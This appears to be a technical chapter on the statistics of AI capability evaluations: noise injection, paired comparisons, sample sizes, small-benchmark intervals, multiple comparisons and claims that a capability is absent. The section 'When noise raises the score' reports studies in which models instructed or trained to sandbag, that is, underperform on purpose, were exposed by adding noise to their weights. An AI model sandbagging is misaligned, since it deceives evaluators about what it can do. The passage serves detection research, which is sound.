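Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compared dropout with additive noise, which changes each activation by a small random amount. They applied both to the upper layers of a language model and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Dropout that switched off 1% of the outputs in those layers lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 67.5%. With additive noise, accuracy was 70.8%.

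The proposed explanation is that additive noise blurs information while dropout removes it, and losing an important unit can disrupt everything that depends on it. The model's training had included neither kind of noise, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. But the comparison covers one model and one test of about 1,200 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The rise of 0.7 points could easily be chance, and the fall of 2.6 points is only moderately strong evidence of a real decline.

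A fall of this size adds few trials when the gap between the capable and incapable systems is wide. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guesser scores 20%, and dropout raises the number of trials Hoeffding's inequality requires only from 24 to 27. If the incapable system scores 60% instead, dropout raises the number from 587 to 1,066.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues used the noise in place of Monte Carlo dropout to detect when a model is making something up. With the temperature at zero, they asked Llama 2 7B each of 1,319 school mathematics problems ten times, with new noise for each answer. The answers varied more on problems that the model got wrong. Adding noise to ordinary sampling also improved detection. When a problem the model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the answers to the first varied more in 76% of pairs, compared with 72% for sampling alone, and the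 model's accuracy hardly changed. Noise can therefore be useful for measuring uncertainty, but this result doesn't justify adding it to a capability test.

### Fresh masks and shared masks

An evaluator who adds noise must also decide how often to redraw it. If every trial uses a new question and a new dropout mask, the trials are independent, and the noise affects the number of trials needed only by changing the success rates. If the whole run uses one mask, every trial tests the same thinned network, which may perform better or worse than most.

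Let s be the success rate with one particular mask, and let p be the average of s over all possible masks. The mask variance is the variance of s from mask to mask. If the evaluator draws R masks and runs m trials with each, always on new questions, then

variance of the score = (mask variance + (p(1 − p) − mask variance) / m) / R

Running more trials per mask shrinks only the second term, and because the first term shrinks only with more masks, the number of masks limits how precisely we can estimate p. This is the design effect again, with masks as the groups.

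In the running example, the rates are 0.2 and 0.4, and the cut-off is 45 successes in 150 trials. Suppose a capable system has a success rate of 0.6 with half of all masks and 0.2 with the other half. Its average over masks is 0.4, and the mask variance is 0.04. An incapable system has a success rate of 0.2 with any mask. The table shows how often the capable system gets 45 or fewer successes.

| Masks × trials with each | Miss rate |
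|---|---|
| 1 × 150 | 50% |
| 5 × 30 | 17% |
| 10 × 15 | 9% |
| 30 × 5 | 3% |
| 150 × 1 | below 1% |

With a single mask, the verdict depends almost entirely on whether that mask is good. Ten thousand trials with a bad mask would only make the wrong verdict more certain. With five masks and unlimited trials for each, the miss rate would still be 19%, the chance that at most one of the five is good. When Hoeffding's inequality is applied to the average over masks, each mask counts as one independent result, so the guarantee requires 150 masks.

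Published experiments differ on this point. Caiado and Hahsler drew new masks for every pass, and Liu, Pourreza and colleagues drew new noise for every answer. The latter reused the same random numbers in all the noisy layers, because independent noise in different layers partly cancels out. This does not make trials dependent, since the next answer gets new numbers. But Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, kept each noisy version of a model for a whole benchmark run. At any one noise level they had five versions, so their data contain only five independent results about the average effect of noise at that level, however long the benchmark is. (They were looking for the best version rather than the average.)

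A shared mask is right when the claim is about one particular thinned network. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) describes networks with a fixed set of masks that the developer creates beforehand and reuses in training and testing. Those masks are part of the configuration, so the evaluator doesn't need to sample others.

New dropout masks don't make repeated answers to the same question independent either. At each setting, Caiado and Hahsler collected 20,000 answers per model, from 100 passes over 200 items. The accuracy of roberta-base-squad2 varied between passes with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the answers within a pass are independent, this implies a variance of 0.197 among answers to the same question and 0.053 between questions. For a claim about new questions, the 20,000 answers therefore give about as much information as 910 independent ones.

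The evaluator should also define what counts as one trial. Gardoș tested image classifiers both with a single noisy pass and with an average over 20 passes. A system that averages 20 passes before answering is a separate configuration with its own success rate, and those 20 passes count as one trial.

### When noise raises the score

Noise can also improve a score. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models they had made underperform, mostly by instructing them to answer wrongly. Some noise levels raised these models' scores, often by a lot, while ordinary models usually gained little or nothing. This is probably because noise can disrupt whatever holds performance back before it damages the ability itself.

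Later work by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also found that noise roughly doubled the scores of models instructed to underperform. But when models had been trained to underperform, their best score with noise was on average only 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where the models were not underperforming. The difference was inconsistent across tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judge the method unreliable.

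Gan and Isola (2026) showed in *Neural Thickets* that ordinary models can improve too. They made thousands of copies of a model, added different random noise to the weights of each, kept the copies that did best on a small set of training questions, and combined their answers to new questions by vote. With 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the best 50 voting, accuracy on school mathematics problems reached 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the grader rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

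Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation. They trained a single set of numbers to add to a model's activations on every question. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard method of further training. If a small change in the right direction can help this much, random noise will sometimes shift the activations in that direction by chance.

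Luck can also make useless noise look helpful on the questions used to select it, so the search for helpful noise needs its own set of questions, as does the search for the best temperature. The incapable rate also needs checking, because noise that only repairs the answer format could raise the scores of weak systems too.

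## Comparing a system with a measured baseline

So far the incapable rate has been a number the evaluator could state in advance, such as the rate of blind guessing. Often the evaluator has to measure it by testing a second system. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new model beats the old one, or whether an agent does better with a new tool than without it. The baseline's score is then uncertain too, so the comparison takes more trials.

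### Twice the trials for each system

Let A be the new system and B the baseline, with n independent trials of each. The evaluator wants to distinguish a lead of Δ from no lead, and calls A better if its share of successes exceeds B's by more than Δ/2.

Hoeffding's argument works as before, applied to A's successes minus B's. Each of the 2n results contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8), so the probability that the difference in shares is off by t or more in one direction is at most exp(nλ²/4 − λnt). This is smallest at λ = 2t, where it equals exp(−nt²). Putting t = Δ/2 gives

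error rate ≤ exp(−nΔ²/4)

n ≥ 4 ln(1/δ) / Δ² for each system

where δ is again the limit on each error rate. For a gap of 0.2 and error rates of 5%, this is 300 trials per system, or 600 in total, compared with 150 when the baseline's rate is known. A gap of 0.05 takes 4,794 trials per system. The number per system doubles because the random errors in the two scores add up, and the total quadruples because there are two systems to run.

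The number of trials given by the bell-curve calculation grows in much the same way. If the baseline's true rate is 0.2 and a capable system's is 0.4, the calculation gives 98 trials for each system instead of 54 for one. Treating a measured baseline as exact makes errors more likely. Sixty trials were enough to separate 0.4 from a known rate of 0.2, but if the evaluator measures both systems with 60 trials each and keeps the same margin of 0.1, the false alarm rate rises from 4.3% to about 10%, and the miss rate from 4.1% to about 9%.

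The evaluator may already have many results for the baseline. With n_A and n_B trials of the two systems, Hoeffding's bound requires

1/n_A + 1/n_B ≤ Δ² / (2 ln(1/δ))

For a gap of 0.2, the right-hand side is 1/149.8. If the baseline has 1,500 trials, the new system needs only 167. If the baseline has 149 or fewer, no number of trials of the new system is enough. Running many trials of the baseline is therefore worthwhile for an evaluator who will compare many systems with it, although any error in its score will shift every comparison in the same direction.

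### The same questions for both systems

If both systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 questions and system B solves 50. If they had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 7 points and could easily be due to chance.

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them solves provide evidence about which is better. If the systems are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose A alone solves 12 questions and B alone solves 2. Equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, with a probability of 1.3%, so this is good evidence that A is better. If A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 20, A still leads by 10 questions, but the probability is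 20%.

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that calculates it exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and uses an approximation otherwise. The library also offers a permutation test, which works for partial credit. It randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each question many times and counts how often the resulting lead is as large as the real one.

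For larger tests, Miller subtracts B's score from A's on every question and calculates an ordinary standard error from these differences. An evaluator who knows only the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the scores can use

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation is usually positive, so pairing gives a more precise answer from the same data, and Miller calls the improvement free.

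Pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The difference between two scores ranges from −1 to 1, twice as wide a range as a single score's, so for a claim about new questions the guarantee takes 8 ln(1/δ)/Δ² questions, or 600 for a gap of 0.2. The bound must hold even if the two systems succeed on opposite questions, which would make the paired difference more variable than an unpaired one. To benefit from pairing, the evaluator has to use the observed disagreements between the systems.

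### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller's formula gives the number of questions a paired comparison needs. It uses the split of variance into question variance and answer variance, but for the difference between two systems. Let x_A and x_B be the systems' success rates on a particular question. The paired question variance is

ω² = variance of x_A + variance of x_B − 2 × covariance of x_A and x_B

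It is zero if one system leads by the same amount on every question. The answer variances, σ_A² and σ_B², don't cancel, because the two systems' random errors on a question are independent. With K_A and K_B answers to each question, the average difference over n questions has variance V/n, where

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

The evaluator declares a difference if the measured lead is far enough from zero. Let z_q be the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share q of the bell curve. For a false alarm rate of α, split equally between the two directions, the cut-off must be z_(α/2) standard errors from zero. For a miss rate of β, it must also be z_β standard errors below the true gap. The gap therefore has to cover both distances:

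Δ = (z_(α/2) + z_β) × √(V/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × V / Δ²

The first of these two equations gives the smallest detectable difference for a test of fixed size. With the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the two distances are 1.96 and 0.84, so the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

In Miller's first example, the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. The evaluator scores each question by the model's probability of giving the right answer, so the answer variances are zero. With ω² equal to 1/9, the formula gives 2.80² × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. With error rates of 5% in a one-directional test, as in the running example, the number would be 1,337.

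The value of 1/9 for ω² is a small error. Miller derives it from success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12, which reduces the number of questions from 969 to 727. The original 969 would be right if the correlation were one third.

The second example has 198 questions, an answer variance of 1/6 for each model and the same ω² of 1/9. With one answer per question from each model, V is 4/9 and the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points. With ten answers, V falls to 13/90 and the smallest detectable difference to 7.5 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but rounding to the nearest tenth gives 13.3 and 7.6.) Even unlimited answers would lower the smallest detectable difference only to 6.6 points, because ω² remains. Using the same number of answers as ten per question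 to answer 1,980 questions once each would lower it to 4.2 points.

When each system answers every question once and the score is pass or fail, V is the share of questions on which the systems disagree, minus Δ². An evaluator can therefore plan the test by guessing how often the systems will disagree. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes 429 questions if the systems disagree on 5% of them, and 1,737 if the systems disagree on 20%.

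All these variances have to come from earlier data, and Miller did not check the planning formula against real results. Qiu made a similar check for the scores of single systems. Qiu used pilots of 15 original questions from GSM-Symbolic to predict how much the standard deviation would grow if 100 problems were drawn from ten templates instead of 100. Over 20 ways of choosing the pilot questions, the median predicted factor was 3.49, and the median factor measured on other questions was 3.52. Single pilots were off by up to 16%. The textbook design effect alone predicted a factor of only 2.77, because it does not account for the 100 templates being a large part of a limited supply.

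### How much noise pairing removes

Wang measured these variances on real tests with a method called all-pairs comparison. The method calculates the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models with results on the same test, and splits that variance into its question and answer parts when there are several answers per question. An evaluator can then see whether a test has a typical noise level or whether some pairs are unusual.

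On most tests there was a typical level. For models with similar scores, the standard error of the paired difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

SE of the difference ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.41 times as large, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. On a test with 500 questions and success rates near 50%, the smallest detectable difference with one answer per question is 6.3 points. By the same rule, the smallest detectable difference in Miller's second example would be about 10 points instead of 13.

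Wang explains the rule with a model in which both systems have the same success rate on any given question, and many questions are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Half of each system's variance then comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in its answers. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the variance from the questions and adds the two variances from the answers, so the variance of the difference is again p(1 − p).

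Real systems differ, so some question variance remains, but answer variance was usually larger at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. The table gives Wang's figures for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.8, which is the difference that the test would detect 80% of the time.

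| Method | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for significance at 5% | True difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points | about 15 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 | about 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | about 11 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 | about 3–6 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. If the true difference is 8 points and the evaluator uses pairing with one answer each, the result will be significant only about half the time.

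The gain from pairing can be even larger when the two systems are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. The paired comparison showed a lead of 1.7 standard errors, which was short of significance. Averaging the results of five successive versions from each run raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

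Some tests are exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question variance made up most of the total variance at a temperature of 0.2, though the total was about the same as at 0.8. On multiple-choice tests where models score close to chance, pairing helps less because two models' results are nearly independent. Subtracting the spread due to inconsistent answers matters most for paired estimates. With five answers per question on MATH500, the estimate of paired question variance was off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

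Averaging over many answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough answers will show that the second is better, but if each model answered by majority vote over many attempts, both would score 100%. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference matters, as with a known baseline.

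### How many runs an agent comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues used a simpler formula to plan comparisons of software agents. They treat one run through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as a single measurement. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, the number of runs for each agent is

runs = 2 × (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

In their experiments, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The table gives the number of runs needed per agent for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

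| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median σ, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, or 9,000 task attempts, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36,000. With a σ of 1.5, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points based on a single run of each agent may be only luck.

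These numbers are correct only for a claim about those 500 tasks, because the spread between runs does not include question variance. The formula is in effect Miller's with ω² set to zero. Wang makes the same criticism of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 command-line tasks and bases its confidence intervals on the variation between runs.

For a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the missing term for variation between tasks can matter more than the number of runs. A σ of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to a paired answer variance of 0.225 per task. Suppose that, for a single run, the standard error due to tasks is half of that due to answers, near the top of the range that Wang typically found on MATH500. The smallest detectable difference is then 3.6 points with nine runs, and still 3.0 with unlimited runs. Detecting a 2-point difference with nine runs would take about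 1,600 tasks.

The restriction to a fixed list of tasks hardly matters for closely related agents. In the comparison of two training runs, the standard error due to tasks was about a sixth of that due to answers. At that ratio, nine runs could detect a difference of 2.2 points on new tasks, compared with 2.0 points on the fixed list.

An estimate of σ from the totals of ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 20 to 55 rather than 36. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each question and averaging those variances over all the questions. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the run totals.

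### Error bars on small benchmarks

The formulas of Miller, Wang, and Bjarnason and colleagues rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Expert-written questions and realistic tasks are expensive, so a specialised test may have only tens or hundreds of them. Large collections often consist of small sub-tests that evaluators should analyse separately.

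The most obvious failure is an interval of zero width. If a system solves all 20 questions on a test, its estimated variance is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals, and others that extended above 100%, when they calculated error bars for published results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

They then ran simulations to see how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests at each rate, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The bell-curve intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow.

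They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed score, with the standard deviation calculated from that rate instead of estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval assumes that all success rates are equally likely before the test. After k successes and m failures, the success rate follows a Beta(k + 1, m + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

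| 95% interval | 3 successes in 10 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2% to 58% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 11% to 61% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7% to 65% | 83% to 100% |

The bell curve also did badly when Bowyer and colleagues simulated comparisons of two systems. For systems tested separately, they recommend drawing many pairs of success rates from the two Beta distributions and looking at the differences, which also gives the probability that one system is better. For the AISI test in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, the probability that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate on that task is about 90%. The earlier calculation that luck would produce such a result 18% of the time used Fisher's exact test. Bowyer and colleagues regard that test as safe but too cautious for small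 samples, because it is equivalent to starting from an extreme assumption against the conclusion.

For paired results, their Bayesian model also estimates how strongly the two systems' successes are correlated. For grouped questions, it estimates how much the groups differ. For these questions, it was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at all sizes. Miller's clustered standard errors, which were not meant for tests with a handful of questions, did not.

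The main simulation favors the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true rates from the same distribution the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide on small tests, but they generally did at least as well as the bell curve. When two paired systems had equal success rates, the Bayesian and bell-curve intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method was clearly more robust only when the rates differed. The bell curve may therefore do less harm in testing whether two systems differ than in measuring how much they differ.

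Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no minimum number of questions, because the number needed also depends on the success rate. Wang considers the bell curve adequate above about 100 questions. At that size the error is small for middling success rates, but not when successes are rare. If the true rate is 2%, a system has a 13% chance of failing all 100 questions, and the bell-curve interval then contains only 0% and misses the true rate. The replacements take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the bell curve for final intervals on a small test, though it remains useful for planning.

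### Comparing many systems

A leaderboard with m systems has m(m − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm 19.2% of the time. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they share models and questions, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

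The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate among the comparisons, reduced the chance of any false alarm in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. It sorts the comparisons by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good. With 15 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/15, the next below 5%/14 and so on, and the method stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

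Mandujano Reyes also tested six real models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without a correction, but only three did after either correction. The other two pairs had differences of 3.3 and 3.7 points, which were not significant after correction even with almost 1,500 questions. One of the three remaining pairs was borderline, since a second reasonable method of analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033.

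Pairing reduced the standard errors in this test from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the same five pairs of models differed significantly with or without it. Pairing mattered more in an overall test of whether all six models are equally good. The chance of seeing such large differences between equal models was 1.3% when the analysis ignored which question each result came from, and 0.05% when it didn't. Mandujano Reyes recommends running this overall test first and then making corrected comparisons between pairs of models, since a significant overall result doesn't show which models differ.

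Correcting for multiple comparisons matters on large benchmarks too. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine older models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, correcting for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction. By the bell-curve calculation, all three would have been significant without it. Chandrahas could not pair the results by question because only total scores were public, and a paired analysis might have confirmed some of these gaps.

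In Miller's first example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions for one comparison. With the Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons, it takes about 1,760, less than twice as many. An evaluator who only wants to know which of five new systems beat a baseline needs five comparisons instead of 15, and about 1,440 questions. The evaluator has to choose the five comparisons before seeing the scores, because picking the most promising pairs afterwards amounts to testing all 15.

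## Concluding that a capability is absent

No number of failures can show that a system's success rate is zero, though a few genuine successes can show that it has a capability. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including the right answer to a question far too hard for it. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds on it at a rate above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. Any claim that a capability is absent needs a threshold like this, so that the evaluator can work out how many failures in a row would rule out a rate that high.

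### The rule of three

If a configuration has a success rate of p and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A configuration with a higher success rate would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. The exact limit is always a little below 3/n, so the rule is slightly conservative.

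| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n | Chance of no successes if the rate is 1% | Chance of no successes if the rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 5.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | below 0.1% | 5.0% |

Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper end after n trials without a success is about 3.7/n. If Claude Mythos Preview had failed all ten of its attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, the result would have ruled out only success rates above 26%.

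A low success rate is still possible after a single success, but showing it takes more trials. By exact calculation, ruling out a success rate of 1% or more takes 473 trials if the evaluator allows one success and 628 if two are allowed. The evaluator has to set this limit before testing. If the evaluator plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after one success, the chance of missing a configuration with a 1% success rate rises from 5% to 7.6%.

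The evaluator also needs the true rate to be far below the threshold. A configuration with a rate of 0.5% will succeed at least once in 299 trials 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% will still do so 26% of the time. Reliably separating a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes about 3,130 trials by the bell-curve calculation.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how easily people can read too much into a score of zero. They had a small model answer each mathematics question 256 times and treated a question as out of reach if the model never got it right. Zero right answers in 256 attempts puts an upper limit of about 1.2% on the model's success rate for that question. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model got no right answers on 16.7% of the test questions it had previously answered correctly one to four times. They take this as a sign that training sacrificed performance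 on the hardest questions. But if the original model had answered these questions another 256 times, it would have scored zero on about 14% of them by chance, assuming that the earlier counts were spread evenly from one to four and matched the true rates. Their results on easier questions are better evidence.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

The upper limit is not the probability that the capability is absent, which also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. Kaur measures the strength of a clean result, meaning one with no successes, by its likelihood ratio. Let p be a rate of harmful answers that would be too high, and let rp be an acceptable rate, where r is a fraction. After n clean trials,

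likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

A ratio below 1 favors the acceptable rate. Kaur sets r to one half because a 50% reduction in harm is the most common claim in safety reports. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the higher one a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%.

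Kaur turns this formula into a table of claims and the number of clean trials each needs.

| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of this rate against half of it fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
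| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The strength of the conclusion depends heavily on which acceptable rate is used as the alternative. After 299 clean trials, the odds of a 1% rate fall by a factor of 20 if the alternative is zero, but only by a factor of 4.5 if it is 0.5%. An evaluator who expects a safe system never to produce the behavior can therefore conclude much more from the same trials than Kaur's last three rows suggest.

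The factor to aim for depends on the prior odds and on how bad each error would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, an evaluator who starts from even odds should release the model only if the test shifts the odds toward safe by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1%, which is feasible, but 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%, which is too many for most tests.

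Kaur also reports that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong a piece of evidence as a single harmful answer. In this case, both results are evidence of safety. A system with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520, and one with a rate of 0.5% would give two or three, so even a single harmful answer favors the lower rate. A single harmful answer is evidence of danger only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result only when that rate is below about 0.13%.

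For very rare harms, the required number of trials exceeds any realistic budget. Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds that the harm is present if its rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, but argues that developers who suspect one is should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Ten times as many prompts would lower the limit to 0.00014%, but only if the extra prompts were independent, since near-copies of existing ones would add little.

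Evaluators can sometimes avoid this limit by testing an easier step that the full task requires. If at most one in ten successes at the step would lead to success at the full task, 299 failures in 299 attempts at the step imply a success rate of at most 0.1% on the full task. Evaluators would need separate evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

### Published claims of absence

Kaur compared the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements, using assumed harm rates rather than measured ones. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them would rule out a harm rate of 1%, as long as the prompts are independent. None can rule out 0.1%. The largest has 2,100 questions, and a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 12% chance of giving no harmful answers to them. For StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, the chance is 73%.

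The suites are worse at comparing two models. The chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and Kaur calculates that raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. These figures account only for the size of each suite. XSTest, the smallest, measures how often a model wrongly refuses safe requests, so a clean result on it would give no information about harm.

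Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied to published evaluation data a test in which the evaluator assumes that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold until the results show otherwise. They found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support their negative findings at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly concluding that at least one is absent. If an evaluator tests 20 capabilities with 299 trials each, and the system succeeds 1% of the time on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one capability will show no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the 20 tests an error rate of 0.25%, which raises the number of trials needed without a success from 299 to 597 per capability. The Simes correction is less strict.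 It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with twice that, and so on up to 5%, but in its basic form it shows only that at least one of the capabilities is below its threshold.

An evaluator who will claim that all 20 capabilities are below their thresholds only if every test is clean, with no successes, doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests. If even one capability has a rate of 1% or more, its own test will be clean at most 5% of the time. 299 trials per capability are therefore enough for a developer who will release a model only after 20 clean tests. If the developer instead wants to publish a separate claim of absence for each capability, regardless of the other results, each test needs 597 trials.

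AI companies often define a capability in words rather than as a success rate. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. It describes Opus 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at this work and not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. This is a judgement about how far the model is from the threshold, and trials alone would support it only weakly. Ten failed attempts at a research project would rule out success rates above 26%, but ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 failed attempts, each of which could be long and expensive.

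A company can also decline to rule a capability out. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches that threshold if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, Astra did reach it. Treating the preliminary results as inconclusive, rather than concluding that the capability was absent, gave OpenAI a reason to prepare stronger protections before the answer was clear.

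### Positive controls

A test that records no successes is weak evidence that a capability is absent if the test would probably have missed it. Suppose a grader recognises only a fifth of real successes, just as the AI judge in *Catching One in Five* caught only a fifth of defects. A system that succeeds 5% of the time would then have a recorded success rate of 1%, so 299 trials with no recorded successes rule out only true rates above 5%. In general, if the test detects a share s of successes, the upper limit on the true success rate after n such trials rises from 3/n to about 3/(sn).

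Poor prompts, missing tools or too little time can hide a capability. A positive control measures how often the whole test procedure finds the capability in a reference model known to have it. The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure gives a positive result for an acceptably safe model.

Kaur uses red-team campaigns to illustrate why both rates matter. In these campaigns, testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model and adapt each attempt to the model's last answer. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 9. About 4,400 prompts with no harmful answer would cut the odds by the same factor if dangerous models answered 0.1% of prompts harmfully and acceptable models 0.05%.

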